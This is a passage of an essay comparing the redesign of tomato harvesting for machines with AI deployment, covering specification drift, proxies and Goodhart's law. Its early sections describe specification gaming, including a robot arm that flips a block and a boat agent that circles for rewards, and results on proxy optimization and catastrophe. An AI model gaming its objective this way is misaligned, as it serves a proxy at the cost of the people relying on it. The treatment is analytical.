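# Changing the Task to Fit the Machine: Harvest Mechanization and AI Deployment

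## Goals, specifications and what happens to qualities left out

When a machine cannot do a job the way people did it, its users can improve the machine or change the job. Changing the job may mean changing the material the machine handles, its surroundings, or the standard for accepting the result. In the twentieth century, growers and plant breeders made such changes so that machines could harvest tomatoes, cotton, sugar beets and wine grapes. The best-known case is the tomato that Californian breeders developed to withstand mechanical harvesting. Companies, hospitals and mathematicians now make similar changes so that artificial intelligence (AI) can answer customers, write software, read medical images and produce proofs that a computer can check.

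Many of these changes are easy to make and harmless. Some also change what counts as doing the job well, and then a quality people cared about can disappear without anyone choosing to give it up.

### Changing a job and keeping its purpose

The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the dishwasher to explain *enveloping*, which means shaping surroundings so that a machine of limited ability can succeed in them. The word comes from industrial robotics, where a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space in which it can work. Engineers built a waterproof box in which a simple machine can clean dishes, so nobody needed an android that could wash them at a sink.

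Floridi describes this as trading difficulty for complexity. He uses "difficulty" to mean the skill a task takes, and "complexity" to mean the number of steps and the amount of memory it needs. Tying a shoelace has few steps but takes nimble fingers, which makes it a bad job for a robot. Nike's 2016 self-lacing shoe replaced the fingers with a sensor, a motor and a system of cables.

The dishwasher also helps define some terms. The *goal* of a task is what the people it serves want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. For dishwashing, the goal is clean, unbroken dishes. The *specification* is the stated or measured standard by which someone accepts, pays for or rewards the work. Specifications usually rely on a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the goal, such as the end of a wash cycle. *Task redesign* is any change to the material, surroundings, method or standard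 of a task so that a machine can do it. The dishwasher's waterproof box changes the surroundings, and buying dishwasher-safe plates changes the material.

Neither change moves the standard away from the goal. A plate washed by machine can be as clean as one washed by hand, and anyone at the table can check. So even a drastic redesign does not by itself defeat the purpose of a task.

Suppose a restaurant judges its kitchen by the number of dishwasher cycles completed, and the staff gradually stop looking at the plates. *Specification drift* is a working label for this kind of change, in which a specification moves away from the goal to suit a machine or its measurement, without anyone deciding to change the goal. Accounting researchers use a related term, surrogation, for when managers come to treat a measure, such as a customer survey score, as the thing it stands for. In the restaurant,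 cleanliness has become an *omitted quality*, one that matters to the goal but has no weight in the specification. The owner could protect it with a *floor*, a minimum level that the work must meet regardless of gains elsewhere. For example, no plate could leave the kitchen with food on it, however many cycles the staff had run.

Floridi expects the pressure to adapt surroundings to AI to keep growing. In a Syndicate symposium on his book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, he described that pressure as relentless and said the open question is how people manage it. Another contributor, Alessandro Blasimme, asked to what degree people are ends or means in the process. This question arises when the surroundings being adapted include people, who may have to phrase a complaint or describe a symptom in a form a program can handle. It hardly arises for a dishwasher, because a household has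 to change little more than its plates.

### Drift, gaming and Goodhart's law

Drift resembles two better-known problems that call for different remedies. One is *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. In another, the designers of a boat-racing agent added rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat went in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

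In both cases, the specification stayed the same and the system found a gap in it. In drift, people change the specification, which can happen even with a simple machine. Gaming and drift can follow one another. If the Lego researchers had looked at the flipped block and started counting it as stacked, gaming would have led to drift.

*Goodhart's law* is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law applies to schools and central banks as much as to software. A proxy may track the goal well in ordinary cases but badly in the unusual cases that a determined search finds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that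 a positive correlation between a measure and a target in some reference data does not establish that the policy with the highest expected measure also has the highest expected target.

The popular version is too strong if read literally. The same work notes that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the target. Much depends on the errors in the measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often the goal and the error take extreme values. If the goal has the heavier tail, meaning very large values are relatively common, a very high score usually reflects real success and selecting for high scores keeps helping. As the error's tail grows heavier, selection first becomes useless and eventually harmful, because the highest scores belong mostly to the cases the measure got most wrong.

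A better-worded reward would have fixed the Lego task. A measure that may weaken under pressure needs to be tested under that pressure. Neither remedy is enough for drift, because the people rewording the reward or testing the measure may have lost sight of what they wanted. Someone also has to compare the current standard with the original purpose.

### A breeder with twelve units of effort

A small model shows what an omission costs and what might make up for it. Suppose a tomato breeder has 12 units of effort to divide among yield, toughness and flavor. Write *y*, *t* and *f* for the units that go to each, and let the true worth of the variety be

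√*y* + √*t* + √*f*.

The square roots give each trait diminishing returns. The first unit of effort put into a trait adds 1 to worth, and the fourth adds only about 0.27. Worth is therefore highest when effort is divided evenly. Four units on each of the three traits give 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

Now suppose that buyers pay for weight and for fruit that arrives whole, but not for flavor. The breeder's specification becomes √*y* + √*t*. Units left in flavor add nothing to that total, so the breeder moves all of them to the other two qualities.

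| Case | Yield | Toughness | Flavor | Measured score | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units, all three traits count | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 12 units, flavor omitted | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 12 units, flavor omitted, floor of 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 18 units, flavor omitted | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 18 units, flavor omitted, floor of 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 5.66 | 7.07 |
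| 18 units, all three traits count | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.90 | 7.35 |

With 12 units and no weight on flavor, the measured score rises by more than a fifth, from 4 to 4.90, while true worth falls from 6 to 4.90. The two final figures are equal because flavor now contributes nothing to true worth. Anyone who watches only the score would think the breeding program had improved.

A floor of 2 units for flavor, half of what flavor would get in the ideal division, brings worth back to 5.89. This recovers about nine-tenths of the loss and lowers the measured score by 0.43. The floor works this well because the square root is steepest near zero, so the first units of a neglected quality add the most worth. A low floor would work much less well for a quality that is worthless below some threshold. Half a vaccine dose, for example, may protect nobody, so a floor set at half a dose may add nothing.

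Higher productivity can also restore worth. If the machine saves enough labor to give the breeder 18 units to spend, worth returns to 6 even with no flavor. A large enough gain can make up for the loss of an omitted quality, so the tomato's blandness alone does not show that the change was a mistake.

That compensation has three limits. The same 18 units would produce 7.35 if flavor counted, so omitting it still lowers the total by 1.35, compared with 1.10 before. The gains and losses also fall on different people. Growers and shippers collect the extra yield and toughness, while the people who eat the tomato lose the flavor and are compensated only if some of the gain reaches them, perhaps as a lower price. Finally, the result depends on adding the traits up. If worth were the product of the three, a tomato without flavor would be worth nothing at any budget, however productive the machine.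 Much of the disagreement over a given redesign is about whether the omitted quality is more like a term in a sum or a factor in a product, which depends on the particular job.

### How far an omitted quality can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the breeder's problem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and because resources are limited, increasing one eventually means reducing another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising the proxy toward its highest attainable value.

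Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to raise a mentioned attribute. The proxy could then still go up, so the process would not have ended. This is why flavor in the breeder's case goes to zero rather than stopping at some modest level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the result is unsurprising and that the final state may not be bad.

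The second theorem shows that, under two conditions, optimizing the proxy will eventually push the person's utility down to or below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the proxy mentions. The first condition is compactness, which here means roughly that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the usual reason for this. It is enough that the benefit of each further unit of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks toward zero, provided that benefits and resource use add up across attributes and that a further unit always takes some minimum amount of resources. The second condition is that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy and some path the robot could take.

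The breeder's model does not meet the second condition. Flavor cannot fall below zero, where it adds nothing, so the damage stops at 1.10. How far an omitted quality can fall matters as much as the fact that it was omitted. A bland tomato is worth less than a good one, but one with poisonous residues can do more harm than the whole crop is worth, so a specification that omits toxicity risks a much larger loss.

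Early results can mislead even where the theorem applies in full. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only revenue and engagement into the objective. Utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens for every pair of attributes they tried. The breeding example can show the same pattern. Suppose the breeder starts with a flavorful, low-yielding variety whose units are divided 2, 2 and 8, which gives a worth of 5.66. Breeding only for yield and toughness raises the worth to 6, when the division reaches 4, 4 and 4. The same policy then lowers it to 4.90, a decline that would not appear in the results of a trial that ended halfway.

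The capability of the system therefore matters. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate, unwanted solution to a slightly faulty specification, where a weaker one would have missed it and done something closer to what the designers meant. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has extended the worry to whole societies that steer by measurable goals. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes will tend to cause catastrophe, even though random or simple behavior would have been safe. They also write, however, that most known cases of reward hacking, their term for gaming, are benign, that designers can typically repair the objective, and that an agent with the right limits on its capability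 produces valuable results from the same flawed objective. A faulty specification in an ordinary deployment is therefore a reason to watch how hard the system optimizes, but it doesn't prove that disaster is coming.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe several ways to avoid the loss in their theorem. If the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, then any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a gain for the person. A weaker version keeps each of these attributes above a minimum. Both are difficult in practice because the unmentioned attributes are numerous and largely unknown, which is also why they were left out. The person can also switch the robot off, which prevents the loss but forgoes any further benefit.

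Updating the objective is more promising. The person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and rewrites the proxy around what now matters most. This guarantees improvement for a while, as long as the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the person can respond. Combining updates with holding the other attributes steady does better still and leads to the best outcome. In the breeder's case, suppose the traits start at 6, 6, 0, and each new specification mentions only the most neglected trait and the most favored one, with the third held fixed. Yield and flavor first share 6 units, and the division becomes 3, 6, 3, worth 5.91. Toughness and flavor then share 9 units, which gives 3, 4.5, 4.5, worth 5.97. Further rounds approach 6, even though no specification mentions more than two traits.

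The person in this model sees the entire state of the world at every interval, including flavor. But if the people who set the specification never taste the tomato, nothing prompts them to update it.

The model also fixes the available resources in advance, so it includes nothing like the machine that raised the breeder's budget from 12 to 18. More resources can delay the point at which leaving out an attribute causes a net loss. Where both conditions hold, they do not remove that point, because the person still ends up worse off once the omitted attribute has fallen further.

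### Paying for the measurable part of the work

Economists had earlier reached a related conclusion about people. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages when they could reward measured output. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents replied that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing so they could drill the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom found conditions under which the opponents are right and a flat salary works better than any bonus.

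Their formal case is a homeowner who hires a contractor. The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and care over detail, which the homeowner cannot. The argument needs three assumptions. An hour spent on one activity is as tiring as an hour spent on the other, so the contractor will shift hours freely toward whatever pays. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without any bonus. And the unmeasured activity is essential: with no attention to it the job is worth nothing, however punctual the finish. (This is the case in which traits multiply.)

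If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor spends every hour on finishing on time and none on care, which makes the job worthless. A penalty for punctuality leads the contractor to spend every hour on care instead. With a flat fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer either activity, so he will divide his time as the homeowner asks. The flat fee is the best contract even if the contractor does not mind financial risk, although aversion to risk was the standard explanation for weak incentives.

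Relax the assumptions and the advice changes. In the teaching example, the best bonus for basic skills rises and falls with

*B*₁ − *B*₂ · (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂),

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, *C*₂₂ is how quickly effort on higher-order thinking grows more burdensome, and *C*₁₂ is how much work on one makes work on the other harder. If the two compete for a teacher's energy, *C*₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks, possibly below zero. If teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, *C*₁₂ is negative, and the bonus should be larger than it would be for basic skills alone.

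The case against bonuses also weakens when someone can measure the neglected quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that incentives for finishing on time are common in commercial construction but rare in home remodeling. They attribute the difference to commercial work being standardized, with quality the buyer can monitor. Factories that pay by the piece likewise tend to inspect the pieces carefully. Splitting the job can also help, if one worker does the measurable tasks with strong incentives and another does the rest on a salary. But some jobs cannot be split. A worker paid by the piece can always work faster by taking less care over the same piece, and a breeder must get yield and flavor from the same plant.

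Where employers cannot measure performance well, they can restrict behavior instead of rewarding it. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of an office ban on personal telephone calls, which is far easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2 percent of working hours. They regard such constraints as substitutes for incentives and expect employers to use them more where performance is hardest to assess, which makes much bureaucracy look more sensible.

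In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply this analysis to machines. They point out that a designer who asks a robot to fetch coffee thinks of one task when there are at least two, because the robot must also avoid hurting anyone in the break room. Designers of a self-driving car can easily reward a fast trip but would struggle to reward the small courtesies that keep traffic moving. It may then be right for them to reward speed less than they could, or to leave an easily measured outcome out of the objective altogether.

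A flat salary, the remedy economists favor, works for people because they will do some work anyway and will take instructions about it. It does not transfer so well to a system that learns only from rewards, because a reward that never varies gives the system nothing to learn from.

Law and custom also fill in terms that a worker's contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room before someone sets a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, and it knocks over the vase. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes walks around the vase, because she knows that courts and employers would blame her for breaking it and that she would blame herself. Systems trained on large amounts of human writing have learned far more about such customs than a box-moving robot has, so the contrast is less stark now than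 in 2018. Whether their training rewards them for acting on what they have learned still depends on what the specification includes.

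## The California tomato harvester and the tomato bred for it

Jack Hanna, a vegetable-crops researcher at the University of California, Davis, is a real counterpart to the breeder with twelve units of effort. He began breeding a tomato for mechanical harvest in the 1940s, just after wartime labor shortages and strikes in the industry. In 1949 he took his progress to the university's agricultural engineers. One of them, Coby Lorenzen, who had trained in aeronautics and knew nothing about tomatoes, began designing a machine to match the tomato Hanna was breeding.

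The tomato bred for the harvester was for processing, not for salads. Friedland and Barton (1976), in *Tomato technology*, list its uses as soups, sauces, ketchup, pastes and prepared foods such as frozen pizza, and note that firms like Del Monte and Hunt almost always bought it from growers in bulk. The harvest therefore had to satisfy growers, who wanted to bring in the crop at a profit, canners, who wanted plenty of sound red fruit, and consumers, who wanted cheap, good products.

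### A plant and a machine, changed in turn

Few people at Davis expected the project to work. A former colleague quoted in de la Peña's (2013) history of the harvester remembered the pair as a "laughing stock" for nearly a decade. Growers had little reason to pay for the work while the Bracero Program supplied most of their harvest labor. The program admitted Mexican farmworkers to the United States for short periods from 1942 to 1964, and in its last years they made up 80 to 90 percent of the tomato harvest's peak workforce. Runsten and LeVeen (1981), in *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture*, report that the growers' association gave Hanna small grants, such as $1,000 in 1956. It paid for a crash program only in 1959, when debate in Congress suggested that the Bracero Program might end.

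Breeding the tomato was harder than building the machine, because a variety that solved one problem tended to bring another. Vandermeer (1981) describes three such varieties in *Agricultural Research and Social Conflict*. A strain from 1943 could take rough handling, but its fruit ripened so unevenly that a machine could probably have used only 30 percent of it. A 1947 type ripened more evenly but caught Verticillium wilt, a common tomato disease. The next one resisted the wilt but bore fruit too small to sell. In 1961 University of California researchers were still testing 248 strains. In Vandermeer's account, the breakthrough was discovering that elongated tomatoes survive rough handling far better than round ones.

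Each part of the machine placed a different demand on the fruit. The table draws on de la Peña's account of the failures, Huffman's (2012) description of the early harvester in *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting*, and a breeding guide from the canning industry.

| Step | What the machine does | What the fruit must do | What happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
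| Cut | A blade severs the plant at soil level | Stay firm | Soft fruit squashed against the blade |
| Lift | The whole plant rides up into the machine | Stay on the vine | Fruit drops before it reaches the shaker |
| Shake | A shaker separates fruit from vine | Let go easily, preferably without its stem | Clinging fruit turned to sauce |
| Sort | Belts carry the fruit past about a dozen workers | Travel evenly and be ripe | Fruit moved irregularly, and sorters threw out the green ones |
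| Load | The fruit drops into bins | Have a thick skin and bear weight | Fruit burst or collapsed under other fruit |

A tomato that came off the vine too easily would fall in the field when the harvester lifted the plant, and one that held on too tightly would be pulped in the shaker. Hanna and Lorenzen worked out many of these compromises on the long drive back to Davis from trials at El Centro. Hanna came to know the machine nearly as well as Lorenzen did, and said he had to learn to "look at a plant mechanically." Whether the fruit would survive the harvester mattered more than its flavor, liquid content, shape or appearance. In 1959 they had a tomato that did survive, an oval, thick-skinned variety named VF-145, which people came to call the square tomato.

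### One pass through the field

Hand pickers went through a field three to six times, taking the ripe fruit and leaving the rest to ripen. A harvester that cuts down the plant can pick it only once. If a field of the 1943 strain bore 20 tons an acre, 6 of those tons would have been usable. The earliest fruit may rot if the harvest is delayed until the green fruit ripens. Breeders therefore needed a vine that sets its fruit in a short period and keeps the ripe fruit in good condition until the rest ripen. *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California* (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010) describes how Hanna selected such vines. Older plants had kept growing and setting fruit all season.

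Uniform ripening depended on more than genes, since two identical plants will ripen a week apart if one gets less water. Growers also had to plant, fertilize and control weeds and pests in ways that kept growth uniform, and Vandermeer notes that many research projects in these areas aimed for uniform growth rather than higher production. Chemists contributed ethephon, a spray that makes the fruit release ethylene and ripen early. The harvester also needed flat land and steady irrigation, so production moved from small fields in the Sacramento Delta and around Davis toward the country near Fresno, where growers could find both. One of the university's farm advisers warned that everybody would have to "re-learn how to grow tomatoes."

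The harvester also changed how tomatoes were hauled and processed. Pickers had filled wooden boxes of about 50 pounds, while the first harvesters filled bins of more than 1,000 pounds and modern ones fill 25,000-pound tubs. Canneries had to rebuild their receiving yards for bulk loads, wash and sort more, and change their working hours. Because the fruit ripened all at once, it also arrived all at once, so researchers in the Midwest developed ways to turn it quickly into concentrate and store it in huge tanks. Between 1971 and 1977, Bishopric Products, a maker of brewery tanks, gave two Purdue University researchers $83,910 for that work. Vandermeer cites this as an example of a company steering research that the public mostly paid for.

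All these changes are enveloping on the scale of an industry. Most of them left the purpose of the crop unchanged, just as the dishwasher's box leaves the purpose of washing dishes unchanged. A flatter field or a bigger bin doesn't make the ketchup worse, provided the fruit survives the bin. It is doubtful whether the same is true of changing the tomato itself.

### The canners' twelve points

A tomato subcommittee of the National Canners Association, the processors' trade body, wrote down what it wanted from breeders of machine-harvested tomatoes. Bates and Strobel (1969), in *Evaluation of Florida-Grown Tomato Cultivars and Breeding Stocks for Thermal Processing*, print the list. In shortened form, the subcommittee asked for:

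1. Fruit that ripens together, with at least 80 percent acceptable and under 5 percent rotten at a single harvest.
2. A range of varieties for different products, maturing at different times.
3. Dependable fruit set, ripening and color under varied conditions.
4. Ripe fruit that separates easily, at least 80 percent of it without stems, but does not drop during cutting and pickup.
5. Firm, resilient fruit that resists bruising, cracking and rupture.
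6. High resistance to cracking before harvest.
7. Resistance to, or tolerance of, the main diseases of each area.
8. A vine that suits the machine and shades the fruit from sunburn.
9. Ripe fruit that keeps on the vine for two weeks or more without much loss of quality.
10. Flavor, color, acidity, solids and viscosity that match or improve on present standards.
11. Seed that germinates and emerges in adverse conditions, particularly cold.
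12. A potential commercial yield of at least 20 tons an acre.

Flavor appears once, in the tenth item, alongside four other qualities. The wording requires a new variety to at least match the present standard. That requirement would work only if someone could detect a variety that fell short and would reject it for that reason.

Extra firmness or yield cannot make up for color that fails the federal grading standard. Bates and Strobel canned their experimental tomatoes and scored them under the federal system, which adds up points for drained weight, wholeness, color and freedom from defects. A "limiting rule" could override the total, so a lot could earn 85 points out of 100 and still be graded substandard because too many of its tomatoes had yellow shoulders.

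This system gave no points for flavor. Bates and Strobel had their analyst taste the samples to detect atypical flavors, and reported that the flavor of the canned tomatoes was uniform. They measured acidity and dissolved solids with instruments and published the readings for each lot. A taster checking for atypical flavors can catch a metallic or spoiled can but will pass a bland tomato, especially if the other samples are bland too. So there was a minimum standard for flavor in practice, but it was much lower than the one the tenth item describes.

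The baseline set by "present standards" also changes over time. Bates and Strobel give no date for the list, but when they printed it, machines were picking 98 percent of California's crop. The tomatoes then in the fields had already been bred for the harvester, so a breeder who compared new varieties with them could have met the tenth item every year while flavor declined slightly each time. This does not establish how far flavor fell or how much of the decline the machine caused.

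Bates and Strobel were pleased that machine harvesting and processing call for many of the same traits. Firm, evenly red, crack-free fruit is good for a cannery whether people or machines pick it, and most of the twelve points have no drawback for the canner.

### What the inspectors graded

The federal standard that Bates and Strobel used for fresh tomatoes dated from 1938, long before the harvester, so it was not written to accommodate the machine. By their description, it covered color, firmness, shape and freedom from decay, mold and damage. The USDA's later *United States Standards for Grades of Tomatoes for Processing* (1983) uses two factors, color and defects. Neither list includes flavor. California's inspection rules, under *Canning Tomatoes* in the California Code of Regulations, have headings for color, worm damage, mold, green fruit, material other than tomatoes and soluble solids,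 but none for taste.

Under the 1983 standard, inspectors sort a sample into categories A, B and C and culls, then compute

percent usable = *A* + 0.85*B* + 0.75*C*,

where each letter is that category's share of the weight. A load with 70 percent in A, 20 in B, 5 in C and 5 percent culls is 90.75 percent usable. Damage from handling lowers the figure gradually. A tomato can lose up to a tenth of its weight to bruising and stay in A, provided no more than one of its seed chambers lies open. Stems longer than one inch keep a tomato out of A, and stems longer than three inches make it a cull. When an instrument measures the color, completely green tomatoes count as culls, but inspectors leave them out of the juice sample from which they take the reading. The standard sets no fixed limit on loose dirt and vines, and lets the parties specify one.

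Several of these provisions would suit a machine-picked load, which contains more stems, clods and green fruit than a careful picker's box. That doesn't show that anyone wrote them for that purpose, and no record has turned up of the rules on green fruit, stems or dirt being changed for machine-picked loads in the 1960s.

A change in what canners would accept is better documented. Nearly all processing tomatoes were grown under contracts that named the seed and set limits on quality, so growers needed the canner's consent to switch to the new variety. Runsten and LeVeen write that mechanization meant lower product quality for processors. Canners were divided at first. As the Bracero Program ended, one group paid more for machine-harvested fruit to encourage mechanization, while another tried to pay less. According to *From Ketchup to California Cuisine* (Carlisle-Cummins 2015), canneries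 had customarily paid a premium for hand-picked tomatoes and then reversed the practice. This change in what canners accepted was a fairly plain case of specification drift, though the canners who made it knew what they were buying.

Grading tomatoes by color protects flavor to some extent. *Assessment of quality in processing tomatoes* (Slaughter, 2018), a set of slides on the state's inspection program, cites experiments from the 1970s in which tomatoes picked at early stages of ripeness were less sweet and had less tomato-like flavor than riper ones. An inspector who insists on red fruit therefore also keeps out some of the worst-tasting fruit. But redness doesn't show whether a ripe VF-145 tastes like a ripe tomato of an older variety. Before the harvester, growers avoided tasteless red tomatoes largely because breeders routinely checked flavor and texture. Hanna set that practice aside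 for a good reason, and the grading system had no check to replace it.

### Six years from curiosity to standard practice

In 1963 about 60 machines picked roughly 1 percent of California's processing tomatoes. By 1968, de la Peña reports, more than 1,450 machines picked 95 percent. Runsten and LeVeen give slightly different yearly figures, which show what happened in the field between those years.

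| Year | Share of crop machine-harvested | Yield, tons per acre | Harvest work, weeks per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0% | 17.3 | 0.152 |
| 1963 | 1.3% | 19.1 | 0.125 |
| 1964 | 3.5% | 21.0 | 0.126 |
| 1965 | 20% | 20.1 | 0.108 |
| 1966 | 70% | 19.3 | 0.092 |
| 1967 | 80% | 17.1 | 0.078 |
| 1968 | 92% | 21.2 | 0.060 |
| 1970 | 100% | 23.8 | 0.046 |
| 1975 | 100% | 24.3 | 0.035 |

Yields had been rising before the machines came, then fell for three years as machines replaced hand picking. Weather may have contributed, but Runsten and LeVeen say that growers adopted the system before the tomato was ready. The available varieties were still so soft and ripened so unevenly that losses were large, and breeders solved this only after 1970. Growers accepted the losses because the Bracero Program had ended, wages jumped 26 percent in a year, and they expected strikes.

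Huffman reports that picking a ton of tomatoes by hand took 5.3 hours of labor in the 1950s. The first harvesters cut this to 2.9 hours, a fall of 45 percent, though Huffman gives it as 60 percent. In the mid-1970s manufacturers added electronic sorters that detect unripe fruit and blow it off the belt. These sorters, along with later improvements to fields, varieties and shakers, reduced the figure to 0.4 hours.

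A harvester cost between $50,000 and $200,000 in the early years. Runsten and LeVeen quote an estimate that it saved growers $5.41 to $7.47 a ton even after interest and depreciation, or about 21 to 29 percent of the $25.40 a ton they received in 1964. The saving came partly from harvesting in one pass instead of several, and partly from paying the sorters on the machine 15 to 25 cents an hour less than pickers. Total output more than doubled, from 3 million tons in 1964 to 7.3 million in 1975, and California's share of the national crop rose from around half in the early 1960s to over 90 percent in 1980.

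### Ten dollars back for each dollar spent

Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, asked whether the harvester had benefited society overall. They compared the gross gain from cheaper harvesting with all public and private spending on research and development, and estimated a return of around 1,000 percent. Applying the savings per ton to the machine-picked part of the 1968 crop gives $24 million to $34 million for that season. The return was still highly favorable after Schmitz and Seckler deducted displaced workers' lost wages, as if someone had compensated them. Nobody did, because the pickers had no organization to demand compensation.

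Economists call this kind of test potential compensation. It shows that the winners could have paid the losers and still come out ahead, which is a weaker finding than that everyone gained. Schmitz and Seckler concluded that policy should spread the benefits and costs of new technology more fairly.

Two later studies estimated the harvester's economic effects. Brandt and French (1981), in *An Analysis of Economic Relationships and Projected Adjustments*, estimated supply and demand equations for the tomato industry, then simulated the 1960s and 1970s without the harvester under several assumptions about the cost of labor. They found that consumer prices were 5 to 15 percent lower with the harvester than they would have been with hand picking. Kim, Schaible and colleagues (1987), in *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting*, used those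 results but accounted for the fact that a few large canners dominated the buying. For 1960 to 1977, they estimated gains of $297 million to $733 million for consumers and about $70 million to $197 million each for growers and canners. Consumers therefore received roughly two-thirds of the total. The growers' gains are uncertain, because under Brandt and French's assumptions about supply, growers as a group lost $62 million in the scenario with the cheapest labor.

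These estimates partly answer a question the breeder's model left open, whether eaters get anything in exchange for the lost flavor. Eaters got a lower price. But Kim and colleagues estimate consumers' gains from prices and quantities, so a blander tomato would reduce their estimate only if it made canners pay less or buy less.

### Who left the fields

The harvest workforce fell from 50,000 in 1964 to 18,000 in 1972, according to a comparison in Friedland and Barton's *Destalking the Wily Tomato* (1975) that Runsten and LeVeen reproduce. Pickers, nearly all men, had stooped in the rows and were paid by the box. About 80 percent of the new workforce were women, most of whom stood sorting tomatoes at a belt that set their pace, for an hourly wage. While hand and machine harvesting were both in use, sorters earned about 20 percent less than pickers.

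Canneries and trucking firms hired more people as output grew, and total employment in the industry was higher after mechanization than before. Brandt and French attribute this to growing demand as well as to the machine. When they isolated the machine's effect, they found that total employment was lower with the machine than without it in every scenario. They estimated that by 1977 the machine was eliminating nearly 20 million hours of seasonal field work a year, or about 40,000 ten-week jobs, and that new cannery and assembly jobs offset much of this loss. Pickers from Mexico, however, were unlikely to get the cannery jobs.

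The number of growers who quit is much less certain. Carlisle-Cummins, whose article UC Davis reprints, writes that 4,428 of 5,000 growers went out of business in five years and calls this 82 percent, but it is 89 percent. Since 4,428 is exactly 82 percent of 5,400, someone may have rounded the starting figure. The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021) also reports a fall of 82 percent by 1971. Yet Runsten and LeVeen list only 1,072 growers in 1964, when machines picked less than 4 percent of the crop, and another count shows 845 still growing tomatoes in 1975. The two series cannot be counts of the same thing, because 5,000 growers on the 129,000 acres harvested in 1963 would have averaged 26 acres each, while the 1,072 averaged 133 the next year.

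The direction is undisputed. Early harvesters needed about 100 acres a season to cover their cost, and 65 percent of the growers in the 1964 table had less than that.

### Intentions and the lawsuit

The political theorist Langdon Winner made the harvester well known outside agriculture with his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* He used the harvester to argue that a technology can favor one group over another without any conspiracy. Winner noted that Friedland and Barton had cleared the original developers of any desire to concentrate the industry in fewer hands. He attributed the concentration to a long-established pattern in which research, invention and corporate profit reinforced one another.

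Runsten and LeVeen put more weight on intention, meaning that of the growers and canners who adopted the machine rather than that of Hanna and Lorenzen. They see the harvester as one of several strategies for keeping control over labor once the supply of braceros stopped. The two accounts are compatible, but theirs better explains the timing, because the machine had been a curiosity for a decade while labor was cheap.

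*No Hands Touch the Land*, an article in *Science for the People* magazine, quotes Friedland calling the university's part in this "social sleepwalking." In the same article, James Kendrick, the vice president for agricultural sciences, admits to a legislative committee that none of the university's 1,500 agricultural scientists was analyzing the effects of its research. Pickers and small growers could see their losses, but nobody responsible for choosing the research was also responsible for looking for those losses.

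In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, a group that supported small farmers, and a number of farmworkers sued the university, arguing that its mechanization research harmed small farmers, laborers, consumers and rural communities. The longest-lasting part of the case concerned the Hatch Act of 1887, which gives federal money to agricultural research. In 1987 a trial judge sided with the plaintiffs and ordered the university to set up a process for checking that this money served the people Congress meant it to help, giving priority to small family farmers. The university's lawyer told the *Los Angeles Times*, in *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*, that he expected the ruling to be reversed and worried about academic freedom.

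He got the reversal in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* (1989). The California Court of Appeal pointed out that the Hatch Act never mentions the small family farmer and that neither the act nor the Department of Agriculture requires such a process. It added that a court is no place to debate national farm policy. The court did not find that the harvester had been harmless, and the trial court had never found that Hatch Act money paid for research that injured anyone.

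The plaintiffs got some of what they wanted by other means. According to Carlisle-Cummins, the bad publicity pushed the university into opening a Small Farm Center in 1979, and the group helped write a 1985 state bill that funded a sustainable agriculture program.

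## Tomato flavor: what was lost and how much the machine caused

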